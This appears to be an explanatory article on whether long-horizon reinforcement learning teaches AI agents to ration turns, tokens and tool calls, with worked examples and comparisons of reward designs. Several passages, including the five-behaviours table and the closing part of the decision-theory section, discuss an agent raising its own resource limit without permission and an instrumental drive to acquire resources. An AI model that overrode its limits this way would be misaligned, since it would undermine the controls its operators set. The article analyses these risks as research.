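# Do AI agents learn to ration their resources from long-horizon training?

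## What does a long-running agent have to budget?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools and reading their results. A coding agent, for example, takes a developer's description of a bug, then reads files, edits them and runs tests until it has a fix or gives up. Each run is limited by how much text the model can take in at once, by the computing time and money needed for everything it writes, and usually by a deadline. Engineers can cap an agent's use of these resources from outside, but it is much less clear whether the agent itself learns to ration them over a task, and from what kind of training.

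### One task, from start to finish

A small case comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the source file and the test file. It edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Then it writes a short message to the user and stops. Each request to run a command or open a file is a tool call. Each round trip, in which the model produces output and gets any tool results back, is a turn, so this fix took four. (Usage varies: Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for the whole stretch from the user's message to the final reply, which can hold hundreds of tool calls. Limits on turns normally count round trips, and that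 is the sense kept below.)

In a harder version of the job, the bug runs through a dozen files, the test suite takes two minutes, and the user wants a patch within the hour. The agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens and must stop after 30 turns. An episode is one attempt, from the first instruction to the end of the run.

Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, typically words or parts of words. The context window is all the text the model can use at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Older Claude models have windows of 200,000 tokens, and most newer ones have windows of a million. Instructions, tool definitions, file contents, test logs and the model's reasoning all take up space in the window, and a single command with long output can use thousands of tokens.

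An agent's harness is the software that runs the tools, enforces the limits and manages the context. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. This complicates any claim about thrift, because when an episode ends within its limits, the model may have used its resources carefully, or the harness may have kept usage down, for instance through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that work can continue.

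Context also differs from turns and time because an agent can recover some of it after use. Compaction frees space by replacing earlier conversation with a summary, though the summary may lose an early instruction. Saving one resource can use more of another. If an agent hands a search to a second agent with its own separate conversation, only the answer enters the first agent's window, but Anthropic counts the second agent's spending towards the same dollar cap. Prompt caching, which reuses computation on text the model has already processed, lowers the bill without freeing any context space.

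### How training shapes the agent's choices

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and it gains much of its knowledge of programming this way. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. It does this by adjusting the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's possible next actions given everything it has seen so far. For example, after a failing test, the policy might make opening the source file likely and searching the web unlikely.

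An outcome reward scores the final result of an episode, not its separate steps. To train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers to mathematics problems and programs that passed test cases, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For the coding agent, a natural outcome reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not. In an example from an Anthropic guide, a flight-booking agent reports that it has made a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide's sample coding evaluation tracks the numbers of turns, tool calls and tokens separately from the graders.

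Many of the relevant experiments use group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at one task, and each attempt's score depends on how it did against the others:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the coding agent makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek-AI used per question, and four of them pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless 20,000-token file read in a successful attempt gets the same positive score as the line that fixed the bug. *DeepSeekMath* also describes process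 supervision, where a second model scores each step, so credit can vary within an attempt.

When all sixteen attempts pass, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group's rewards. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing old attempts in training, lists this among the method's weaknesses and says it is most evident on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. The variant in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the group average but skips the division, which would turn the scores above into +0.75 and −0.25.

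### Kinds of budget

A budget is the limit on a resource for one episode. It binds when it is tight enough that the agent can fail the task by using the resource badly. A budget of thirty turns does not bind on the login fix, which takes four, but it may well bind on the bug that runs through a dozen files.

Budgets differ first in what they limit. In *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents can judge their own resource use, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate internal budgets, which the model's own computation uses up, from external budgets of money, time or stock, which its actions commit in the world. Their external case is a simulated warehouse that an agent runs for 24 weeks under limits on cost, time and storage. These limits conflict, since holding more stock raises revenue but fills the building. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) studies another external budget,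 a spending cap on priced tools, where a paid call may return nothing useful and prices may change. One episode can have several kinds of budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gives its search agents one allowance of tool calls and another of output tokens, and only successful calls count against the first. Some budgets mix internal and external use. Lin and colleagues class a 160-turn cap on software repair as internal, though the agent uses some of those turns to run other people's code. The coding agent's hour is mixed in the same way, since it includes both model computation and waiting for tests.

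A budget can be hard or advisory. A hard budget ends the episode when the agent reaches it, which is called truncation. In Anthropic's developer kit, an agent that hits its turn limit before finishing returns an error and no final result; a limit of two turns would have stopped the login fix before the edit. An advisory budget only gives the agent a target. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one such budget, a token allowance for a whole run, as a "soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting enforces a limit on the output of each request.

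Then there is what the agent can see. In the setup of Lamb and colleagues, every turn brings a plain-language statement of the total budget and of the allowance left, meaning the part not yet spent. The bookkeeping is simple:

allowance at the next turn = allowance now − cost of this turn

Each turn reduces the budget by one if the budget is in turns, by the number of tokens the model wrote if it is in tokens, and by the number of calls executed if it is in tool calls. The policy can then depend on the task, the history so far, the total budget and the amount left. A module in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) provides similar information without any training by adding a block to each round that lists the used and remaining calls for every tool.

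A budget can be more or less visible to the agent. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares an agent that sees its number of remaining calls with one that sees only the price per call, a total budget of $10,000 and the calls made so far. At $50 a call, after 60 calls, the second agent has to work out that 140 remain. A budget is fully hidden when the harness enforces it but it doesn't appear in the model's context. Deadlines often fall between these cases. If a user writes "within the hour", the agent has been told the limit, but nothing shows it how much of the hour has gone unless the harness supplies the time or the agent checks a clock.

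### Five behaviours that look alike

People call an agent "budget-aware" for quite different behaviours. The table separates five of them. Unless otherwise noted, the coding agent has used 22 of its 30 turns.

| Behaviour | Case | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the allowance left | It puts its remaining turns at eight. | Its figure matches the harness's log when no counter is in view. |
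| Estimating the need left | It predicts that the fix will take five more turns. | Its predictions match what it goes on to spend when nothing cuts the episode short. |
| Rationing | It stops exploring and edits the likeliest file, so as to leave a turn for the tests. | From the same point in the same task, it spends differently when only the allowance changes, and in a way that suits the work still to do. |
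| Conserving when there is no need to | With 165,000 tokens free and little left to do, it skips the final test run to save space. | It cuts useful work although the allowance it can see covers the need several times over. |
| Obtaining more | It asks the user for ten more turns, or changes the setting that limits them. | It takes a step that enlarges the allowance. |

An agent's remaining allowance has to be distinguished from its remaining need, because eight turns are plenty for a job that needs two but too few for one that needs twenty. The term "remaining budget" can refer to either. Lamb and colleagues use it for the allowance left, while Lin and colleagues use it for what the agent will still spend before it finishes. Lin and colleagues also argue that an agent with no estimate of its need cannot sensibly abandon a hopeless task, ask for more resources or divide its budget among parts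 of the job.

Rationing can be hard to tell apart from needless conservation from outside, because the difference depends on the budget information the agent had. Anthropic's token countdown for task budgets counts each new piece of text once, however often the developer's program resends the conversation. If that program also keeps its own tally and subtracts the resent text, the countdown falls too fast and Claude wraps up earlier than the real budget requires. An observer with the true figures would see no reason for the agent to stop, but the agent is rationing based on the number in its context.

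An agent that does shorter, sloppier work at 180,000 tokens may be handling a crowded context window badly rather than rationing its budget. A model's accuracy and recall get worse as its window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. The cleanest way to tell the two explanations apart is to keep the conversation the same and change only the stated budget.

Compliance is the share of episodes in which the agent stops within the budget without being forced to, whether or not it solves the task. An agent that quits on its first turn therefore has perfect compliance but solves no tasks. That agent would score zero on success within budget, which is the share of episodes in which the agent solves the task without overspending. But this measure alone can't distinguish an agent that rations from one that is always quick.

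An agent can obtain more resources in ways that range from polite to alarming. Asking the user for ten extra turns is often the right thing to do, and Lin and colleagues count the decision to request resources among the uses of budget awareness. Rewriting the limit without permission is much more worrying, although both would show up as a larger allowance.

One remaining question is what training teaches. Under a pure outcome reward, an episode that passes the tests with 60,000 tokens gets the same score as one that passes with 190,000, which suggests that an agent has no reason to use fewer tokens. But waste does lower the reward if a hard limit ends the episode before the agent makes the fix. Experiments are needed to show whether that indirect pressure is enough to teach rationing, or whether overuse must carry its own penalty.

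The other question is how far rationing generalizes. An agent that has learned to ration turns on coding tasks while it can see a counter may not ration dollars in a warehouse task, or may stop rationing when the counter is removed. In that case, rationing would be a narrow skill. But it could instead reflect an instrumental disposition, a general tendency to conserve, protect or obtain whatever resources help to reach a goal. The fifth row of the table would then deserve more attention than the third.

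## When does rewarding the final result make an agent economise?

When the coding agent is rewarded only for the final result and has a hard limit on turns, wasting a turn lowers its expected reward only if it might have needed that turn for the fix. The size of the loss depends on how many turns are left, and a small example can quantify it.

### What one more step is worth

The agent's situation is described by the state of the task, s, and the allowance left, b. An action a moves the task to a new state s′ and leaves an allowance of b′ = b − cost(a).

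V(s, b) is the best chance of success that any policy has from that point. It equals 1 once the agent has solved the task and 0 if the allowance runs out first. In between,

V(s, b) = the maximum, over the actions the agent can afford, of the average of V(s′, b′)

where the average runs over the ways the action might turn out.

Suppose the agent has to fix a bug and can choose between two methods. A quick fix takes 1 step and works 40% of the time. A careful fix takes 3 steps and works 95% of the time. The agent sees immediately whether a fix has worked, can try again while it has enough steps left, and has the same odds on every try. The value of its position therefore depends only on its remaining allowance, b, so we can write it as V(b).

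With one step, the agent can only try the quick fix, so V(1) = 0.40. With two, it can try the quick fix again in the 60% of cases where the first attempt fails, so V(2) = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64. With three, it can choose between up to three quick fixes, which succeed 78.4% of the time, and one careful fix, which succeeds 95% of the time, so V(3) = 0.95. With four, it has time for one quick fix and one careful fix.

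| Steps left, b | Best first move | V(b) | Gain from the last step added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | quick | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | quick | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 3 | careful | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 4 | either | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 5 | either | 0.982 | 0.012 |
| 6 | careful | 0.998 | 0.016 |

The best first move changes with the allowance. That is rationing, and it follows from a reward that counts only passing tests.

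The last column shows how much a wasted step lowers the agent's success rate, and so its expected reward. Wasting one of three steps lowers the success rate from 95% to 64%, while wasting one of four lowers it from 97% to 95%. Training has to detect these drops from noisy successes and failures. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), detecting the first drop takes about 23 attempts with the wasted step and 23 without, and detecting the second takes about 1,500 of each.

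With 30 steps, wasting some hardly reduces the reward. An agent that only tries quick fixes fails about once in 4.5 million episodes, and one that only tries careful fixes fails even less often. The careful agent uses about 3.2 steps on average, roughly a quarter more than the quick agent's 2.5, for almost the same reward. Even an agent that opens ten irrelevant files before its first quick fix fails only about once in 27,000 episodes.

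Real coding agents show a similar flattening. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains open coding models on real software repositories, varied the turn limit from 25 to 150 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. The share of issues solved rose to 61.4% but levelled off beyond 125 turns. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another coding agent, gained at most 2% from a context limit above 32,000 tokens. Each curve describes a single trained policy, so it only approximates V(b), and a limit that is loose on average may still bind on the hardest issues. But in a training run with generous limits, an extra step is probably worth very little in most episodes.

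### Budgets in decision theory

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, rewards and the odds of moving between states, and those odds depend only on the present state and action. A constrained process also gives each action a cost and sets a limit, β:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ β

Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, trace this version to Beutler and Ross (1985) and Altman (1999). They also explain why one might prefer a limit to a fixed penalty. If a self-driving car's score combines speed and crashes with fixed weights, enough speed can make up for a crash, and the manufacturer can't control how the best policy balances the two. With a limit on crashes, the manufacturer can control that balance.

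The drawback is that the designer must choose β before training and can't change it afterwards. Budgeted decision processes, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, remove this restriction by training one policy that takes β as an input and has to perform well for every β in a range. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous states and unknown probabilities, and tested it on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving. Their policy chooses both an action and the budget to carry into the next step, so the budget becomes part of the state. They draw the starting budgets for training uniformly from the whole range, so the policy trains on tight budgets as well as loose ones.

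Their constraint applies to average resource use, which is weaker than the limits most agents face. A policy that takes one step in half its episodes and five in the other half satisfies an average limit of three, but a harness that stops every episode at three steps would cut off the longer half. V(b) above assumes a limit on each episode. Carrara and colleagues also define the best policy so that, among policies with equal reward, the one that uses the fewest resources is preferred, whereas a plain outcome reward has no such tie-break.

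*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds a changing budget to the state. It allows several budgets at once and distinguishes the states in which the agent has too little budget left for any action. A coding agent can get into a similar position if it has one turn left and hasn't found the faulty file. Every continuation from there fails, so the agent learns nothing from comparing them and has to learn from the turns that led there instead.

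### Why the agent needs to know what is left

Suppose the harness sets the budget to two or three steps with equal chance. An agent that sees the budget uses quick fixes when it has two steps and a careful fix when it has three, and succeeds (64% + 95%) ÷ 2 = 79.5% of the time. An agent that doesn't see it has to use the same plan for both budgets. If it starts with the careful fix, it can succeed only when the budget is three steps, for 47.5% overall. Its best plan is to use quick fixes throughout, which succeeds (64% + 78.4%) ÷ 2 = 71.2% of the time, 8.3 percentage points below the agent that sees the budget.

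*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) makes the general argument that when a task has a built-in deadline, the time remaining is part of the state. An agent that can't observe it will confuse situations that look alike but call for different actions. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can stay where it is or jump. It earns 1 for jumping but loses 1 on every later step, so it should jump at the last possible moment. Without a clock it can't tell when that is, and the best it can do is never jump.

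Another of their examples is closer to rationing. The agent drives a vehicle stuck in a queue, nine slots from an exit, and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. With unlimited time, a driver who always stays in the queue is certain to arrive, while one who always overtakes arrives about 35% of the time. With only nine steps, their chances fall to 0.2% and 13%. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with a clock learned when to take the risk, based on its position and the time left. Agents without one learned fixed mixtures of the two moves, which varied with the random starting point of training. So an agent can learn to ration from a reward for arrival and a visible deadline, at least in a world with nine positions and two actions.

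An agent does not always need to be told how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never changes, the agent only needs to know the elapsed time, which it can track itself. A language model can in principle count the turns in its own transcript, but the count becomes unreliable after its context is compacted and helps little if the limit varies without notice. *SWE-Master* avoids the problem by printing the step number, the maximum and the steps remaining after every turn.

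A different drawback of a fixed limit is that the agent never has to look at the counter. If every training episode allows three steps, the best policy is to always use the careful fix, but an agent that does this never succeeds when given two steps. An agent trained only with two steps learns to use quick fixes, and when given three it succeeds 78.4% of the time, although 95% is possible. Either agent might look well adapted to its budget during training. Lamb and colleagues therefore draw each episode's budget at random from a set of values, much as Carrara and colleagues did.

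Limits in training often differ from limits in use, too. The coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gets 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context in training, but 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens in evaluation. The training limits are lower because running many attempts per task is expensive. An agent that learned to finish within 60 turns could rush unnecessarily when it has 150.

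### What training does with attempts that run out

That gap raises the question of whether a training limit should count as part of the task. Pardo and colleagues say it should if the task has a real deadline. If the limit only serves to restart the episode, they recommend treating the cut-off as an interruption and using the agent's own estimate of how well it would have done afterwards. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps went on hopping for at least a million steps. When the deadline was real and the robot could see it, their robot learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, because only distance counted.

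Group-relative training keeps no such estimate of future success, so its users have cruder options. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one bug. Five pass the tests in time and three run out of turns, but one of those three had fixed the bug and never submitted the patch. The table shows each attempt's score after subtracting the group average, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

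| Treatment of the three truncated attempts | Each of the five successes | Truncated, patch correct | Truncated, patch wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three earn 0 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Masked and left out of the average | 0 | no update | no update |
| Masked but still counted as 0 in the average | +0.375 | no update | no update |
| Unsubmitted patch graded at full reward | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
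| Unsubmitted patch graded at half reward | +0.3125 | −0.1875 | −0.6875 |

In the first row, training makes the agent less likely to repeat what the three slow attempts did. In the second row, the agent learns nothing, although the group contained a clear lesson about finishing in time. Masking can even favour reaching the limit. An agent that submits a wrong patch gets a negative score, while one that keeps working until the limit gets no score, so training discourages the submission but not the stalling.

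*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual reason for masking. The model writes one long answer to a mathematics problem, and by default an answer that hits the length limit gets a punitive reward. Some of those answers contain sound reasoning that needed more room, so the punishment adds noise. Masking them, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering, raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. A later step in the same series added a soft length penalty and raised the score from 38 to 41. That penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer gets +1, so one with 18,432 tokens gets 0.5. With this penalty, the reward depends directly on length as well as on the outcome.

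Masking seems to remove pressure to be brief. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both techniques on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. Masking gave the longest responses of the methods compared and the soft penalty the shortest, though neither improved accuracy in that setting. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that the better choice depends on the limit. Masking helped in the first stage of training, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, when it was about 32,000, the model did better and wrote more concisely if overlong answers received a negative reward. A likely explanation is that a tight limit cuts off many good solutions, while a loose one mostly cuts off rambling. If so, counting answers that hit the limit as failures teaches economy best when the limit leaves enough room for a competent attempt. All of these results come from single long answers, where the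 model isn't dividing a budget among tool calls.

For agents, Together AI used compact filtering, which extends masking to every attempt that reaches the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute timeout. The reason was different from the one in *DAPO*. An agent may write a correct patch early, fail to recognise it, and go on to edit random files. Rewarding the whole attempt also strengthens the random edits (the fourth row of the table). Under compact filtering, an agent earns a reward only if it submits. In the training run that Together AI plotted, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose, so the agent economised on one resource but used more of another. It also learned to write around 2,000 tokens when tracking down a bug and only 100 to 200 when running a script. That is a sensible use of tokens, but these examples show the agent adjusting to the difficulty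 of the step rather than to how much of its allowance was left.

*SWE-Master* first gave zero reward to attempts that ran out of tokens or turns. Early in training, this happened to about 20% of attempts, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting unit tests and never submitted. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. But 24.3% of the truncated attempts had already fixed the issue, so *SWE-Master* changed the harness to submit whatever patch existed at the cut-off and gave correct patches half the normal reward, as in the last row of the table. An agent still does better by finishing in time, but a late success is no longer as bad as a failure. Training became stable. The number of turns rose along with the reward, even though the agent could see how many turns remained, so the smaller reward and visible counter together did not make this agent use fewer turns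 overall. It may have been right to use more, since extra turns were still solving extra issues.

*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent with 4 billion parameters, also gives half the reward to a correct attempt that hits a limit. It switches off masking and replaces the linear length penalty with a logarithmic one. A success that finishes without hitting a limit earns the full reward if it uses at most N tokens, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if it uses a larger number n, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The filter for uninformative groups is based on raw success, so it discards any group in which every attempt passes. The length penalty therefore never acts on easy bugs, where attempts differ only in how much they waste. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, instead penalises hitting the cap only when the answer is unsuccessful, and adds a bonus for fully correct answers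 that the agent reaches without being forced to answer.

These teams trained their agents within about a year of each other, but they handled runs that hit the turn limit quite differently. We therefore can't tell whether an agent had any reason to avoid the limit just from knowing that it was trained with an outcome reward and a turn limit.

### Other causes of short and long episodes

Discounting is an older way to create time pressure. It multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 for every step taken. With a factor of 0.99 and 30 steps available, always using the quick fix earns an average of about 0.975, and always using the careful fix about 0.969. Without discounting, the reward could not separate these two habits. But discounting applies the same time pressure however many steps the agent has left, and heavy discounting distorts the choice. At a factor of 0.8, quick fixes earn more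 than the careful fix even with exactly three steps, although choosing them lowers the success rate from 95% to 78.4%. Lamb and colleagues do not discount, so any pressure to finish early comes from the budget and the penalties attached to it.

Group-relative training can also change the length of episodes unintentionally, because its original version divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that, as a result, training discourages long failures less than short ones. Each token in a failed attempt of 40,000 tokens is penalised a quarter as much as each token in a failed attempt of 10,000. Among successes, the same division favours short ones. Correct answers therefore become shorter and wrong answers longer, for reasons unrelated to any budget. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), likewise, a model trained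 on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer responses than one trained only on correct ones.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to groups in which nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. When the budget is loose and attempts rarely run out, this enlarges the penalty for those that do. If seven of eight attempts pass and one runs out, the failed attempt scores −0.875 without the division and about −2.65 with it. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, and in their experiments it stopped incorrect responses from growing longer and longer. *SWE-Master*, Together AI, and Lamb and colleagues all adopt these corrections, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends them when responses grow longer but no more accurate. Trends in response length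 from uncorrected training runs are weak evidence for or against rationing.

Some rewards are designed to make an agent's runs longer or shorter. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each tool call, up to 15%, so a correct answer after 30 calls receives a higher reward than the same answer after five. The bonus encourages the agent to try several wordings of a query. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) penalises each reasoning token, with a smaller penalty at higher requested effort levels, and sets no hard limit. A model trained this way learns to respond to an instruction about effort, which doesn't require it to track its remaining resources.

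Sometimes an agent also takes longer because something has broken. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error caused 98.3% of full-summary attempts to fail during compaction. The agents lost track of finished work and repeated it, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would have penalised the agents for extra turns that the configuration error caused.

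### When rationing is the best policy

An agent rewarded only for the final result has reason to ration if its budget is tight enough to constrain it and running out earns less reward than finishing. In the example, a budget of three steps constrains the agent, but a budget of 30 hardly does. If training excludes every cut-off attempt from the loss, even a tight budget may have little effect on what the agent learns.

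To adapt to its budget, the agent must be able to see or work out how much of it is left. The budget must also vary enough between training episodes to call for different behaviour. Training with budgets of 28, 29 and 30 steps, for example, would not teach the agent to adapt, because the same plan is close to the best for all three.

Meeting these conditions makes rationing the best policy, but doesn't ensure that the agent learns it. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the agent already shows at least sometimes. If the agent never tries a careful fix when it has three steps, it can't discover that this works better. And since all the tokens of an attempt share one score, training can identify a file read as wasteful only if, over many attempts, those that include it fail more often. This effect is hard to detect in an episode of a hundred turns, because many other choices differ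 as well. These difficulties are the main reason to penalise excessive resource use directly, as most of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compare do.

These values also imply, less comfortably, that the outcome reward favours getting more steps when the budget is tight and the training environment allows it. An agent can always leave an extra step unused, so V(b + 1) is never lower than V(b), and it is higher wherever the budget binds. An agent with two steps left succeeds 64% of the time. If it could spend one of them on an action that added two more, it would have three and succeed 95% of the time. The outcome reward favours such an action for the same reason that it favours careful spending, whether the agent asks the user for more steps or changes the limit. With 30 steps left, the agent would gain almost nothing from it.

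## Does training on task success alone teach rationing?

Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested this directly. They trained eleven versions of one agent on the same tasks, with the same prompts and learning method, and varied only the reward. One version earned a reward for solving the task, however much it spent, while the other ten earned rewards that also depended on the budget. Every version received its total and remaining budget at every turn, so unequal information about the budget can't explain differences in thrift.

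### The experiment

Lamb and colleagues trained agents from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests use AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands for a user by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. They set budgets in steps (blocks of code), API calls (requests from the code to an app) or tokens written by the agent, and trained a separate agent for each kind of budget. They also trained agents in BabyAI, a text-based gridworld where the agent finds objects and opens doors on a budget of turns. The two model sizes and four kinds of budget give eight settings.

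In AppWorld, the budgets are based on how many steps the success-only agent used per episode. For the larger model, the training budgets are 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps, which match the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of that agent's use.

Exceeding the stated budget neither ends the success-only agent's attempt nor lowers its reward. Each attempt runs until the agent declares the task finished or reaches 40 steps (50 for the smaller model). A solution in 35 steps earns the same reward whether the stated budget is 10 or 29. The agent rarely uses more than 29 steps, so the 40-step limit seldom stops it.

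### What the success-only agent learned

Telling a model its budget does little without further training. At a budget of 36 steps, the loosest in the test, the untrained 9B model solved 37% of tasks within budget and the untrained 4B model solved 19%. Many of the failures probably occurred because the models couldn't do the tasks at all. But the 9B model also overran every size of token budget in more than half of its episodes.

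Training on success alone improved these results, but compliance stayed weak, and the agent solved fewer tasks within budget than the better budget-trained agents. This was because it used about the same amount of resources whatever budget it was given, though it did use more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It had learned something about how much a task needs but hardly anything about adjusting to its budget. Budget-trained agents used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks.

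The clearest sign of the difference is how many API calls an agent packs into one step. A block of code costs one step however many calls it contains, and the prompt gives every agent this advice, warning that one call per step "wastes budget". These are the averages for the 9B agents at a budget of 15 steps:

| Agent | API calls per step |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.45 |
| Success only | 1.03 |
| Three budget-trained agents | 1.63 to 1.76 |

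Success-only training made the agent less economical with steps than the model it started from. A likely reason is that the reward didn't penalize extra steps, and checking each result before making the next call is safer. AppWorld's general instructions also call for small chunks of code. The three budget-trained agents made more calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The averages exclude episodes that ran over budget, including many by the success-only agent.

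Packing several API calls into one step saves steps but not calls. When the budget was in API calls, even the budget-trained agents made about the same number of calls whatever their allowance, although they made far more on harder tasks. Agents may have less room to ration API calls, since a task requires certain calls and they can save only by skipping the others.

### Ten rewards that depend on the budget

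The ten budget-dependent rewards differ in when they start to penalise spending and how severely. In the formulas below, R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if not, u is the amount spent divided by the budget, and e is the overspend as a fraction of the budget (zero if there is none). σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The right-hand columns apply each formula to a budget of 20 steps.

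| Reward | Formula | Solved in 10 | Solved in 30 | Failed in 10 | Failed in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trunc | R at the cut-off | 1 | 0 (stopped at 20) | 0 | 0 (stopped at 20) |
| Gate | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2e) | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, u/2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
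| Dual | R − ½ min(e, 1), minus Λ if u > 1 | 1 | 0.75 − Λ | 0 | −0.25 − Λ |

Trunc stops the agent before any action that would exceed the budget. Gate lets the agent continue but gives no reward for success after the budget is exceeded. Linear-Cost penalizes spending from the first step, so a solution in 10 steps earns more than one in 18. Sigmoid-Gate penalizes only spending over the budget, and the penalty grows gradually with the overspend.

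Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with a price, Λ, for overspending at all. Each training budget has its own price, which starts at zero and rises while more than 5% of attempts at that budget overspend. For the 9B model, the change at each update is

change in Λ = 0.06 × (share of attempts that overspend − 0.05)

If 45% of attempts overspend, the penalty Λ rises by 0.024 per update and reaches its cap of 0.5 after about 21 of the 120 training updates. The cap ensures that a late success never scores below a failure within budget. Separate penalties for tight and loose budgets stop the agent from making up for overruns on the tight ones by complying with the loose ones.

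### An outcome reward with a deadline

Gate is an outcome reward with no cost term, but it counts a success only if it comes in time. This condition can reverse what the agent learns from the same attempts.

If eight attempts at one task all succeed, four within budget and four late, the success-only reward scores all eight at zero relative to the group average. Gate scores the four timely attempts at +0.5 and the four late ones at −0.5. If instead one attempt succeeds late and seven fail within budget, the success-only reward gives the late success +0.875 and reinforces everything in it, including the overspending. Gate gives all eight a score of zero. Gate-Neg gives the late success −0.875 and each failure +0.125, so training moves the agent away from the only attempt that found the answer.

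To rank the ten rewards, Lamb and colleagues found the highest success within budget at each budget and measured how far every reward fell short of it. These are the average shortfalls over the eight settings, in percentage points:

| Reward | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 |
| Gate | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 |
| Trunc | 7.56 |

Gate comes within half a point of the most elaborate reward. It also kept overruns fairly small, although it penalizes large and small overruns equally. Sigmoid-Gate had the outright best result most often, at 20.1% of budgets. Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance but solved fewer tasks, which fits the example above, since it teaches an agent that it is better to quit within budget than to succeed after exceeding it. Linear-Cost's penalty for early spending brought no clear benefit. The success-only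 agent isn't in this ranking, and not every budget-dependent reward beat it in every setting.

Gate and Trunc lead to different results even though they give the same reward in every column of the table above. They differ in which steps the agent learns from. Gate keeps the steps taken after the budget has run out in the training data, and these receive a negative score whenever another attempt in the group succeeded in time. Trunc stops each attempt when the budget runs out, so it produces no such steps. Lamb and colleagues take the comparison as support for letting agents exceed the budget in training, though Trunc's shorter attempts take less compute to generate.

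The worst result, a gap of 14.01 points, came from Linear-Mag, a reward adapted from the length penalty in *DAPO*. It includes Dual's penalty for how far an attempt exceeds its budget, but not the separate penalty for exceeding it at all. An agent that solves a task 10% over budget still receives 0.95, so it has little incentive to finish on time. Rate, which uses only the penalty for exceeding the budget at all, did better, with a gap of 7.46 points. But if all eight attempts in a group exceed the budget, they receive the same penalty, which cancels out when each reward is compared with the group average. The size penalty can still rank these attempts, so each part of Dual compensates for the other's weakness.

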